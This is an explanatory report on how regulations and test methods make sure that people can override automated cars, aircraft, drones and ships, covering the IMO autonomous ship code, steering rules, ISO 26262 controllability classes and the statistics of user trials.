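The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and published the results in June 2025. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. It identified problems with fatigue, boredom, the loss of cross-checking, the detection of an incapacitated pilot, and toilet breaks, which would leave the controls unattended.

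A resting pilot makes a poor fallback because people think slowly for some time after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Air France flight 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. A pilot who had to wake up, reach the cockpit and work out what was wrong would have had very little of that time left. EASA's finding doesn't permanently rule out having one pilot fly while the other rests. The objection would be weaker if the cockpit could detect an unresponsive pilot and fly safely until the other was fully awake, but that would need a fallback closer to Garmin's Autoland than to today's airliner autopilots.

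### Drones beyond the operator's sight

US rules for small drones, in Part 107 of the same regulations, put one person in charge of each flight. This remote pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it follows the rules. The pilot must also make sure that the drone would pose no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if control were lost "for any reason", which includes a broken radio link as well as a pilot's mistake.

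Part 107 normally requires someone to keep the drone in sight. An operator can ask the FAA to waive that requirement, but the FAA cannot waive the duty concerning loss of control. The operator has to meet that duty in advance, for example by choosing a route over empty ground or setting up a suitable automatic return.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate Part 108 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. Automation would fly the drones while staff supervised through a simplified interface without hand-flying controls, much like remote assistance for robotaxis. This reduces the chance that someone relying on delayed video will fly a drone into something, but it leaves staff few options if the automation is wrong.

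### Manual steering on conventional ships

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) has long allowed ships to use an autopilot, provided somebody can take the helm. In heavy traffic, poor visibility or any other hazardous situation, the crew must be able to switch to manual steering immediately, and the officer on watch must have a qualified helmsman available without delay. A responsible officer must make or supervise any change between automatic and manual steering. The crew must also test manual steering after long use of the autopilot and before entering waters that call for special caution.

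SOLAS also requires a main and an auxiliary steering gear, arranged so that the failure of one doesn't disable the other. With the ship at full speed, the main gear must be able to swing the rudder from 35 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other within 28 seconds. The auxiliary gear only has to move it from 15 degrees on one side to 15 degrees on the other within 60 seconds, at half speed or 7 knots, whichever is faster. That is about a fifth of the main gear's rate, so a crew using the auxiliary gear needs to slow down and start turns early.

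If the controls on the bridge fail, sailors can steer from the steering gear compartment at the stern. The compartment must have a means of disconnecting the bridge's control system, so this is a hard-wired override in the sense used earlier. Crews must practise emergency steering at least every three months, including direct control from the compartment, communication with the bridge and the use of alternative power supplies. Few car or aircraft rules require people to practise using a backup that often on the actual vehicle. A ship can meet all of these requirements only if someone is on board to go to the compartment.

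### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships on which automation or people ashore do some of the crew's work. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) has applied since 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so almost every provision uses "should". It covers cargo ships and the centres that control them from ashore, if the country that registers the ship decides that existing rules are impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships. A single automated function can bring a ship under the code, even if the ship has a full crew.

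Every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. Each should have enough time before taking command to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship.

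Read literally, the requirement for the master to be on board conflicts with the code's provisions on rescue. A ship without a crew should be able to pick up people in distress, accommodate them safely and give them a way to talk to the remote operations centre. Once it has picked them up, there are persons on board, so the master should be on board too. The requirement was almost certainly not meant to apply in this case, but the text contains no exception for rescued people.

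The code defines an override as taking control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation, so a person on board can override a person ashore as well as a machine. It should be possible to override the navigation system from anywhere the ship's navigation can be controlled. The override should be simple, be independent of the system it controls, and give control immediately.

The word "independent" comes close to requiring a hard-wired override. A switch on the bridge that disconnects the navigation computer from the steering gear would qualify. A command from shore has to travel over a communications link and through electronics on the ship. These can be separate from the navigation computer, but the remote override still won't work if the satellite link fails, so the code relies on the ship to reach a safe state by itself.

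The override provision is in a part of the code whose chapters the registering country may waive if they don't suit the ship. Another provision, which applies to every ship under the code, requires operators to be able to intervene or override "if required", but does not include the details about simplicity and independence.

### Remote operations centres

A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it controls. Its operators should be at least as well qualified as the seafarers they replace. The link to a ship should keep its capacity after any single failure, and more important data should take priority when capacity falls. A failure at the centre should not endanger the ship. If an intruder compromises the centre, the ship should enter a fallback state until somebody can take control securely.

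Only one place at a time should be able to control the ship. The centre and the ship should both clearly show which place has control, and control should not be lost during a transfer. These provisions address the confusion over steering on the USS John S. McCain, although that ship would have been exempt as a warship.

The code does not limit how many ships one operator or master may look after. Each ship needs its own document setting minimum staffing, and a centre with several ships needs an overall plan that every country concerned has approved. Adding a second ship may mean reviewing the original approval. Alerts should be sorted by ship so that staff can pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. This helps on an ordinary day, but it may not be enough if a storm or a satellite failure leaves many ships needing help at once, as many vehicles did in the San Francisco blackout.

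### Degraded states, fallbacks and records

The code distinguishes a fault in one system from a situation that the whole ship cannot handle. Each automated system has an operational design domain, and the ship has an "operational envelope", which describes what the ship can do and under what conditions.

| Condition | Meaning in the code | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degraded state | A system has left its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | One of two radars fails in open sea | Continue, perhaps more slowly |
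| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope | The link to shore fails near a busy port | Enter a predefined state, such as holding position |
| Beyond the fallback state | The ship leaves its envelope and the fallback does not hold | The thrusters lose power while the ship is holding position | Carry out a contingency plan, such as anchoring and calling a tug |

The code leaves the choice of fallback states to the designer, which is reasonable because the safest state depends on where the ship is. The designer has to define the states in advance, along with the steps for entering and leaving them, and show that they keep the situation from getting worse. If the risk assessment requires it, more than one independent fallback should be available at all times. The ship should alert its operators when it enters a fallback state and when it needs to enter one but can't.

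The chapters use inconsistent terms. One treats a fault that leaves the ship within its envelope as a degraded state, while another uses "fallback state" for continuing at reduced performance after a failure. An engineer and an inspector could disagree about which state a ship was in, and so about whether it should have raised an alarm.

Other provisions cover the equipment needed for a fallback. Engines and electrical systems should support the predefined fallback states and tolerate losing the link to shore. It should be possible to drop the anchor automatically or by remote control, whereas the Dali relied on a crewman to release it.

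Ships should also keep records from which investigators can reconstruct the whole operation, including remote commands and automated decisions. An earlier draft of the MASS Code listed degraded states and fallback responses, with their times, among the things to record. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), the association of ship classification societies (IACS), Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom proposed deleting that item because the general duty to log data already covered it. The adopted code does not list them separately. A complete record would have to include fallbacks anyway, but listing them explicitly would have made it easier to compare how often they happen on different ships.

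The minimum storage period is 30 days. A voyage from China to northern Europe around the Cape of Good Hope is roughly 14,000 nautical miles and takes about 36 days at 16 knots. If the operator keeps data only for the minimum period, the record of a near miss in the first week could be gone by the time the ship arrives. Investigators and the country where the ship is registered can ask for the data. The same four sponsors had suggested, in square brackets, also giving access to ports and coastal states, but the adopted text does not include them.

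### Whether a master ashore is really in control

A master ashore could be responsible for a ship but lack the information, time, authority or means to act on that responsibility. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. The gap is also a legal problem under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 requires countries to exercise effective control over the ships they register and to put each one in the charge of a qualified master. Article 98 requires them to make masters help people in danger at sea. A master whose ship has no means of lifting anyone out of the water could not carry out that duty, regardless of certification.

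Leite Neves da Luz also gives the best reply, which is that the code both names a responsible person and attaches conditions to the job. These include understandable information, "ample time" to take over, a working link, an independent override and records that show whether intervention was possible. A country that approved a ship without these would be ignoring the code. On this reading, the master's responsibility is tied to means of intervention that the operator has had to demonstrate.

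Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, makes a different objection, based on a late draft of the code. If people must always oversee the ship, it is doubtful whether any function is autonomous as the code defines it. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a navigation system can choose its own course while somebody is able to overrule it, just as a lift moves without human help even though passengers can press the stop button. The objection is stronger against a provision that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the task. Someone watching several ships could not meet that standard for all of them at once, and the takeover experiments with drivers suggest that it is optimistic even for one ship.

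IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records one delegation's view that there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as an extension of the bridge. The code leaves that decision to the country where the ship is registered. The committee also saw no need yet for separate provisions on which of the master's tasks others may perform, and it postponed a Saudi proposal on interaction between people and automation.

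The reply is persuasive about what the code requires, but much less so about what a master will be able to do. "Ample time" has no set figure, unlike the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157. The Dali hit the bridge four minutes and nine seconds after its first blackout. A master ashore who needed two minutes to switch attention from another ship and understand the alarms would have had about two minutes left. With no crew aboard, nobody could have closed the breakers by hand, as the electrician did. A ship without a crew therefore needs breakers that close automatically or by remote control, because the master's authority would be of little use without them.

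The country where a ship is registered decides whether the means of intervention are good enough, and owners can choose where to register. This makes the test that Leite Neves da Luz proposes for the coming trial period important. The test would examine attempted overrides under time pressure, with poor connections and during simultaneous alerts from several ships, instead of counting voyages that ended without an accident.

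### The timetable to binding rules

The trial period, which the IMO calls the experience-building phase, still needs a framework. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) assigns that work to the Maritime Safety Committee's 112th session. The session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so it had produced no outcome by early December.

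The IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian classification society DNV, describes 2032 as the earliest date and notes that the committee accepted it might have to revisit the timeline. The summary adds that the IMO can adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete. This prevents a slow trial from blocking the rules indefinitely, but it also means the provisions on remote masters could become binding before anyone has good evidence that they work.

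### Authority and surviving equipment compared

| | Airliner | Conventional ship | Ship under the autonomous ship code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has final authority | The pilot in command, on board | The master, on board | The master, on board or ashore |
| How that person overrides the automation | A button on the control wheel, or force on the controls | Manual steering, available immediately in hazardous situations | A simple, independent override wherever navigation can be controlled |
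| What must be possible after a single failure | Continued safe flight and landing | Steering with the other steering gear | A link at full capacity, and safe operation by other means if the navigation system fails |
| What the last fallback needs | Working flight controls and someone to fly | Power or muscle at the rudder, and someone to steer | Enough power and machinery to hold a predefined state |
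| Status | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |

The law in both sectors gives one person the final say, but the automation doesn't always have to carry out that person's commands. US rules make the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of an aircraft, yet the FAA has approved Airbus aircraft whose computers prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits. Legal authority determines who makes decisions and is responsible for them, but what that person can physically do depends on the design rules.

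The larger difference is in what must keep working after a failure. An airliner can't stop, so its rules require the controls to keep working well enough for a landing, and they describe in some detail how hard the crew may have to work. A ship can usually wait somewhere, so the new code can allow the loss of navigation, provided that the ship reaches a state it can hold. This lower standard is probably sufficient in open sea. In a narrow channel with a bridge ahead, a ship is more like an airliner, and its operators would do better to plan for keeping it under control than for stopping it.

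## Testing whether an override and its fallback work

The code for autonomous ships calls for an override that is simple, independent and immediate, but testers still have to check that each ship's override meets these requirements. Overrides in cars and aircraft need the same check. It is best to test the equipment in a workshop before bringing in volunteers, because an undetected fault could hurt them.

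### The test sequence

Engineers start by disabling the main software and then using the override. They should do this once with the computer's power cut and once with its program hung, because a hung program may keep sending its last command, such as five degrees of left steering, and the override has to overrule it. They should measure the result at the brake, motor or rudder and not rely on a dashboard light. An override that stops working in this test isn't hard-wired, so the vehicle needs another control that works when the main software fails.

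Next, testers inject faults one at a time, such as a cut wire, a stuck sensor or a flat battery, and then in combination. If 20 parts can each fail in one way, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many to try on a real vehicle. The pairs most worth trying share a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance job, or include a fault that stays hidden until a second one occurs. On the Dali, breakers left in manual mode did no harm until a wire came loose. Official approval tests are unlikely to find such pairs, so the manufacturer has to look for them. Under Regulation 171, UNECE requires the approval authority to simulate a failure in at least one unit of a driver assistance system, but tells it not to check several simultaneous failures.

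Ordinary users should try the override only after that, and without knowing what is about to happen. For an airliner, these users are line pilots, not test pilots. The code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research association, also includes the question of whether a driver impaired by, for example, age or motion sickness could control a failure.

The fourth step is to check whether the override can be triggered by accident. Testers rest a knee on the wheel, let a bag slide against the stop button and drive over potholes. They also need many hours of normal use. If no accidental override occurs in *T* hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per hour (at 95% confidence). For a 300-hour test, that is about one accidental override every 100 hours.

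Finally, testers run the whole fallback with nobody helping. They ignore every warning, let the vehicle reach its safe state, leave it there for as long as help might take to arrive, and then recover it. They test recovery too because it can start a new failure. The Dali had its second blackout about a minute after the crew had restored power after the first.

### Controllability classes

Before the user tests, someone has to decide how many participants must succeed. For cars, the usual measure is controllability, the probability that the people involved can avoid harm after something goes wrong. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, divides controllability into four classes.

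| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The controllability class affects how carefully the manufacturer has to build the part. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) explains that engineers combine controllability with the severity of the possible harm and the probability of being in the situation to get an integrity level from A, the least strict, to D. For a fault that could kill someone in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. A user test that overestimates how well drivers can control the fault can therefore lead to a less dependable part.

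Experts sometimes assign the controllability class themselves. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders*, Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2015) had skilled motorcyclists rate unintended acceleration and braking on real motorcycles. The riders largely agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show that a commuter could keep control.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out. Mode confusion can occur even when everything works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

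### How many people a test needs

If each person succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* people in a row succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least *p*, the test needs enough people that *p*ⁿ is at most 0.05. If one person fails, the test needs considerably more people.

| Success rate to show | People needed if nobody fails | People needed if one fails |
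| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testers often use 20 people. If the true success rate were 85%, all 20 would succeed only 3.9% of the time, so 20 successes support a rate of at least 85%. That is below the 90% that defines C2, but 20 successes out of 20 count as adequate evidence for C2 under ISO 26262 guidance. Hardly anybody runs the 299 trials needed to show C1, and engineers commonly rely on expert judgement instead.

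A good design can also fail a small test. If 95% of drivers can handle a fault, a test with 20 drivers has only a 36% chance of ending without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. In a simulator experiment in *Ozone* (2026), ten drivers each went through ten takeover scenarios. Those 100 trials are much weaker evidence than trials with 100 different drivers would be, because one slow driver can fail several times.

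Approval tests of the car's own behaviour use far fewer runs. Under Regulation 171, a car passes a basic track test with two good runs, and may repeat the test once if one of them fails. A system that fails one run in five would pass about 90% of the time. The authority can ask for more runs and also examines the manufacturer's own evidence, so the track test is more a spot check than a measurement of reliability.

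### Why a warning spoils the result

People who know that a fault is coming watch the road, keep their hands near the wheel and rehearse what to do. Training also makes people respond faster, because they don't have to work out which control to use.

*Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* (Wiggerich) tested whether drivers could avoid an obstacle they weren't told to expect. On a German test track, 39 people who had never used a Level 2 system were told only that they would be judging a new car's comfort. Twenty used Autopilot in a Tesla Model 3, and 19 drove the same car by hand. After they had followed another car for half an hour, it suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary dummy car, which a helper had kept in a tent until then. Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the dummy car, and none of the manual drivers did.

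A group passed the test only if no driver hit the target, the observer rated no reaction as dangerous, and drivers stayed on average more than one second from a collision. The Autopilot group met the last criterion with an average of 1.26 seconds, even though about half of its drivers came closer than one second, so an average is a poor pass mark. The difference between three collisions and none could be due to chance (*p* = 0.079), and the drivers were first-time users of 2021 software. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method than for how Autopilot performs today.

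BMW researchers Witt, Raisch and colleagues got a better result in real traffic in Phoenix, reported in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. A safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the hard shoulder while the participant's hands were off the wheel. All 18 drivers with usable video steered back, within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. But the safety driver triggered the drift only when the participant was attentive and the road beside the car was clear. Some participants also steered so hard that the safety driver had to help steady the car.

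Suppose 95% of attentive drivers can handle a fault but only 60% of inattentive ones can. If a quarter of drivers on the road are inattentive, about 86% of all drivers can handle it. A test that includes only attentive drivers would put the fault in class C2 when it belongs in C3.

Participants' age and background also matter. The 24 participants in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) came from one university community and were 23 to 36 years old. The 48 in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of failures that occur without warning, were under 28 on average. Tests on such groups, like those on the young volunteers in the takeover experiments, can't establish what 90% of drivers can do.

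### Measuring the result

Four measures cover most of what a reviewer needs.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Missed-override rate | Attempts that lack the required effect within the time limit ÷ all attempts |
| Accidental-override rate | Unintended overrides ÷ hours of automated operation |
| Time to effect | Time when the vehicle responds − time when the person acts |
| Safe-state share | Fallbacks that reach the intended safe state ÷ all fallbacks that started or should have started |

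The missed-override rate leaves out people who never try to override. A sleeping driver makes no attempt, so the rate can be zero even when the car drives into a barrier. Testers therefore also need to count people who should have intervened but didn't. For time to effect, the slowest results matter more than the average.

Before measuring the share of fallbacks that reach the intended safe state, testers need to write down what that state is. Otherwise, a car that stops in the fast lane can count as a success because it stopped. The total must also include fallbacks that should have started but did not, or a system that never detects its own faults would get a perfect score.

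Recording whether the person could have done any better is also useful. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* counts hard braking as a driving error even if the situation left the driver no choice, because the purpose is to judge the driver and the automated system together, and a design that forces everyone to brake hard is a bad one.

### Why few interventions can be a bad sign

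Companies like to report that people rarely have to intervene. The number of interventions depends on two things, apart from unnecessary ones:

*interventions* = *events that need one* × *share that people catch*

| Per 10,000 km | Events that need an intervention | Share caught | Interventions | Events missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good automation, attentive drivers | 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
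| Poor automation, inattentive drivers | 10 | 19% | 1.9 | 8.1 |

These two hypothetical cars have the same intervention count, but one misses 81 times as many events as the other. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because drivers may be growing complacent while the software improves.

To tell the two apart, a company can search its recordings for events that needed an intervention, whether or not anybody acted, and check where the driver was looking. The yearly report that UNECE requires under Regulation 171 would not be enough, because it includes automatic stops after a driver fails to respond and cases where the system switched itself off, but not driver overrides.

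### An invented review

The car, tests and figures in this example are invented. The car has a level 2 system, and its manufacturer says drivers can override it by braking or steering. A review team wants to show that at least 90% of drivers can do so safely, so it recruits 29 unwarned drivers for each test and allows no failures.

When the main computer freezes while still commanding power, pressing the brake pedal cuts the drive within 0.2 seconds. All 29 drivers then stop before reaching a foam car in their lane, and the speed control stays off afterwards.

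In the steering test, another 29 drivers follow a van at 60 km/h with the speed control set to 100 km/h. A sign directs them onto a slip road with a bend of 100 metres radius. They turn the wheel, and the automatic steering disengages as it should. But the speed control stays active and, with no van in front, accelerates the car at 1.5 m/s². After four seconds, the car is doing about 82 km/h, and the sideways acceleration in the bend has risen from 2.8 to 5.1 m/s². Twenty-four drivers notice and brake in time. Five run out of their lane, and four of them say afterwards that they thought turning the wheel had switched everything off.

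The car fails by the team's own standard, which was that drivers should stay safe, although Regulation 171 would allow this partial override. The team required that the car not speed up by itself after a steering override, but it sped up every time, so the missed-override rate is 100%. Counting only the five drivers who left their lane would have given a rate of 17% and obscured how often the others had to rescue the situation.

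The engineers first consider switching off the speed control whenever the driver steers. They reject this because the car would slow down unexpectedly each time the driver avoided a pothole, perhaps with a lorry close behind. In the redesign, the speed control can still slow the car after a steering override but cannot speed it up until the driver presses "resume". The car informs the driver of this with a tone and a message.

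The team then repeats the tests from the beginning, because new software can break something that used to work. It also recruits new drivers, since the previous ones know what to expect.

| Test | First design | Redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake override with the computer frozen | Pass | Pass |
| Unwarned drivers, braking | 29 of 29 safe | 29 of 29 safe |
| Unwarned drivers, steering | 24 of 29 safe | 29 of 29 safe |
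| Accidental overrides | Not reached | 12 in 300 hours |
| Fallbacks ending on the hard shoulder | Not reached | 57 of 60 |

Potholes cause most of the accidental overrides, and one every 25 hours is tolerable because the driver only has to press a button. The three fallbacks that missed the shoulder stopped in the lane because a lorry was alongside. Stopping there may have been the right choice, but the team had named the shoulder as the intended safe state, so it records all three as misses and asks the manufacturer to justify them. It approves the steering override as controllable by at least 90% of drivers but has no basis for claiming 99%.

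### Simulation, tracks and real traffic

| Method | Can show | Cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Thousands of fault combinations, including ones too dangerous to stage | Faults missing from the model, or how people act when the danger is real |
| Track test | Real brakes and steering forces, and a surprised driver | Very rare events, or habits that form over months |
| In-service monitoring | Long-term habits, unusual places and poor maintenance | Events that the vehicle doesn't record, or what would have happened without the override |

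Simulation is most useful for extending what researchers have measured. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* recorded how drivers steered in 28 failure conditions and used the results to simulate more. The simulated driver left the road before taking over in about one failure in 100, which was a lower bound. A track test would need hundreds of people to measure a risk that small. But the simulation's accuracy depends on the driver behaviour it is based on, and the real participants responded later when they had a second task.

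Road tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) tested handovers in a BMW 740d with a level 3 system for traffic jams. They used the owner's manual to map the car's modes and list ways the driver or the car could misread a signal, then drove the car near Düsseldorf.

On one drive, the traffic ahead sped up just after the system had started, and the car prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but his hands were touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect them. The car did not respond to the pedal until he gripped the wheel properly, as UN Regulation 157 requires. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could have given a spoken or other audible reminder to grip the wheel.

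On another drive, the display showed that automated driving was "ending soon" but not when. The manual also did not explain how to start the car's hands-free level 2 mode, which began when the driver let go of the wheel.

These were pilot tests, so they don't show how often drivers would have these problems or how dangerous they are. Other drivers took over without trouble when they didn't need to accelerate. Van der Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to find every situation that could cause confusion. The ignored accelerator is still a useful finding, because the car would have passed a test that checked only whether it followed the regulation.

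Some problems that earlier tests miss appear only after months of use. Monitoring can reveal them, but sometimes only after someone has been hurt. EUCAR recommends checking after production starts whether drivers are losing skills or misusing the system. For vehicles under UN Regulation 185, draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) includes reporting templates with thresholds for critical events.

### Warning signs

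Any of these is a reason to ask for a new test:

- Nobody has used the override since delivery, or only while the vehicle was parked.
- The test report gives an average time to effect but not the slowest one.
- The participants were employees, knew what would happen or had taken part before.
- Drivers or crew members disagree about what stays on after an override.
- A backup that should start automatically has been in manual mode for months.
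- The indicator light gets its signal from the button and not from the motor or brake.
- The software has changed since the last full test.
- Interventions are becoming rarer, and nobody checks whether users are paying attention.
- The company decided what counted as a safe state after seeing where the vehicle stopped.
- Every fallback test ended when the vehicle stopped, and nobody has practised recovering it.
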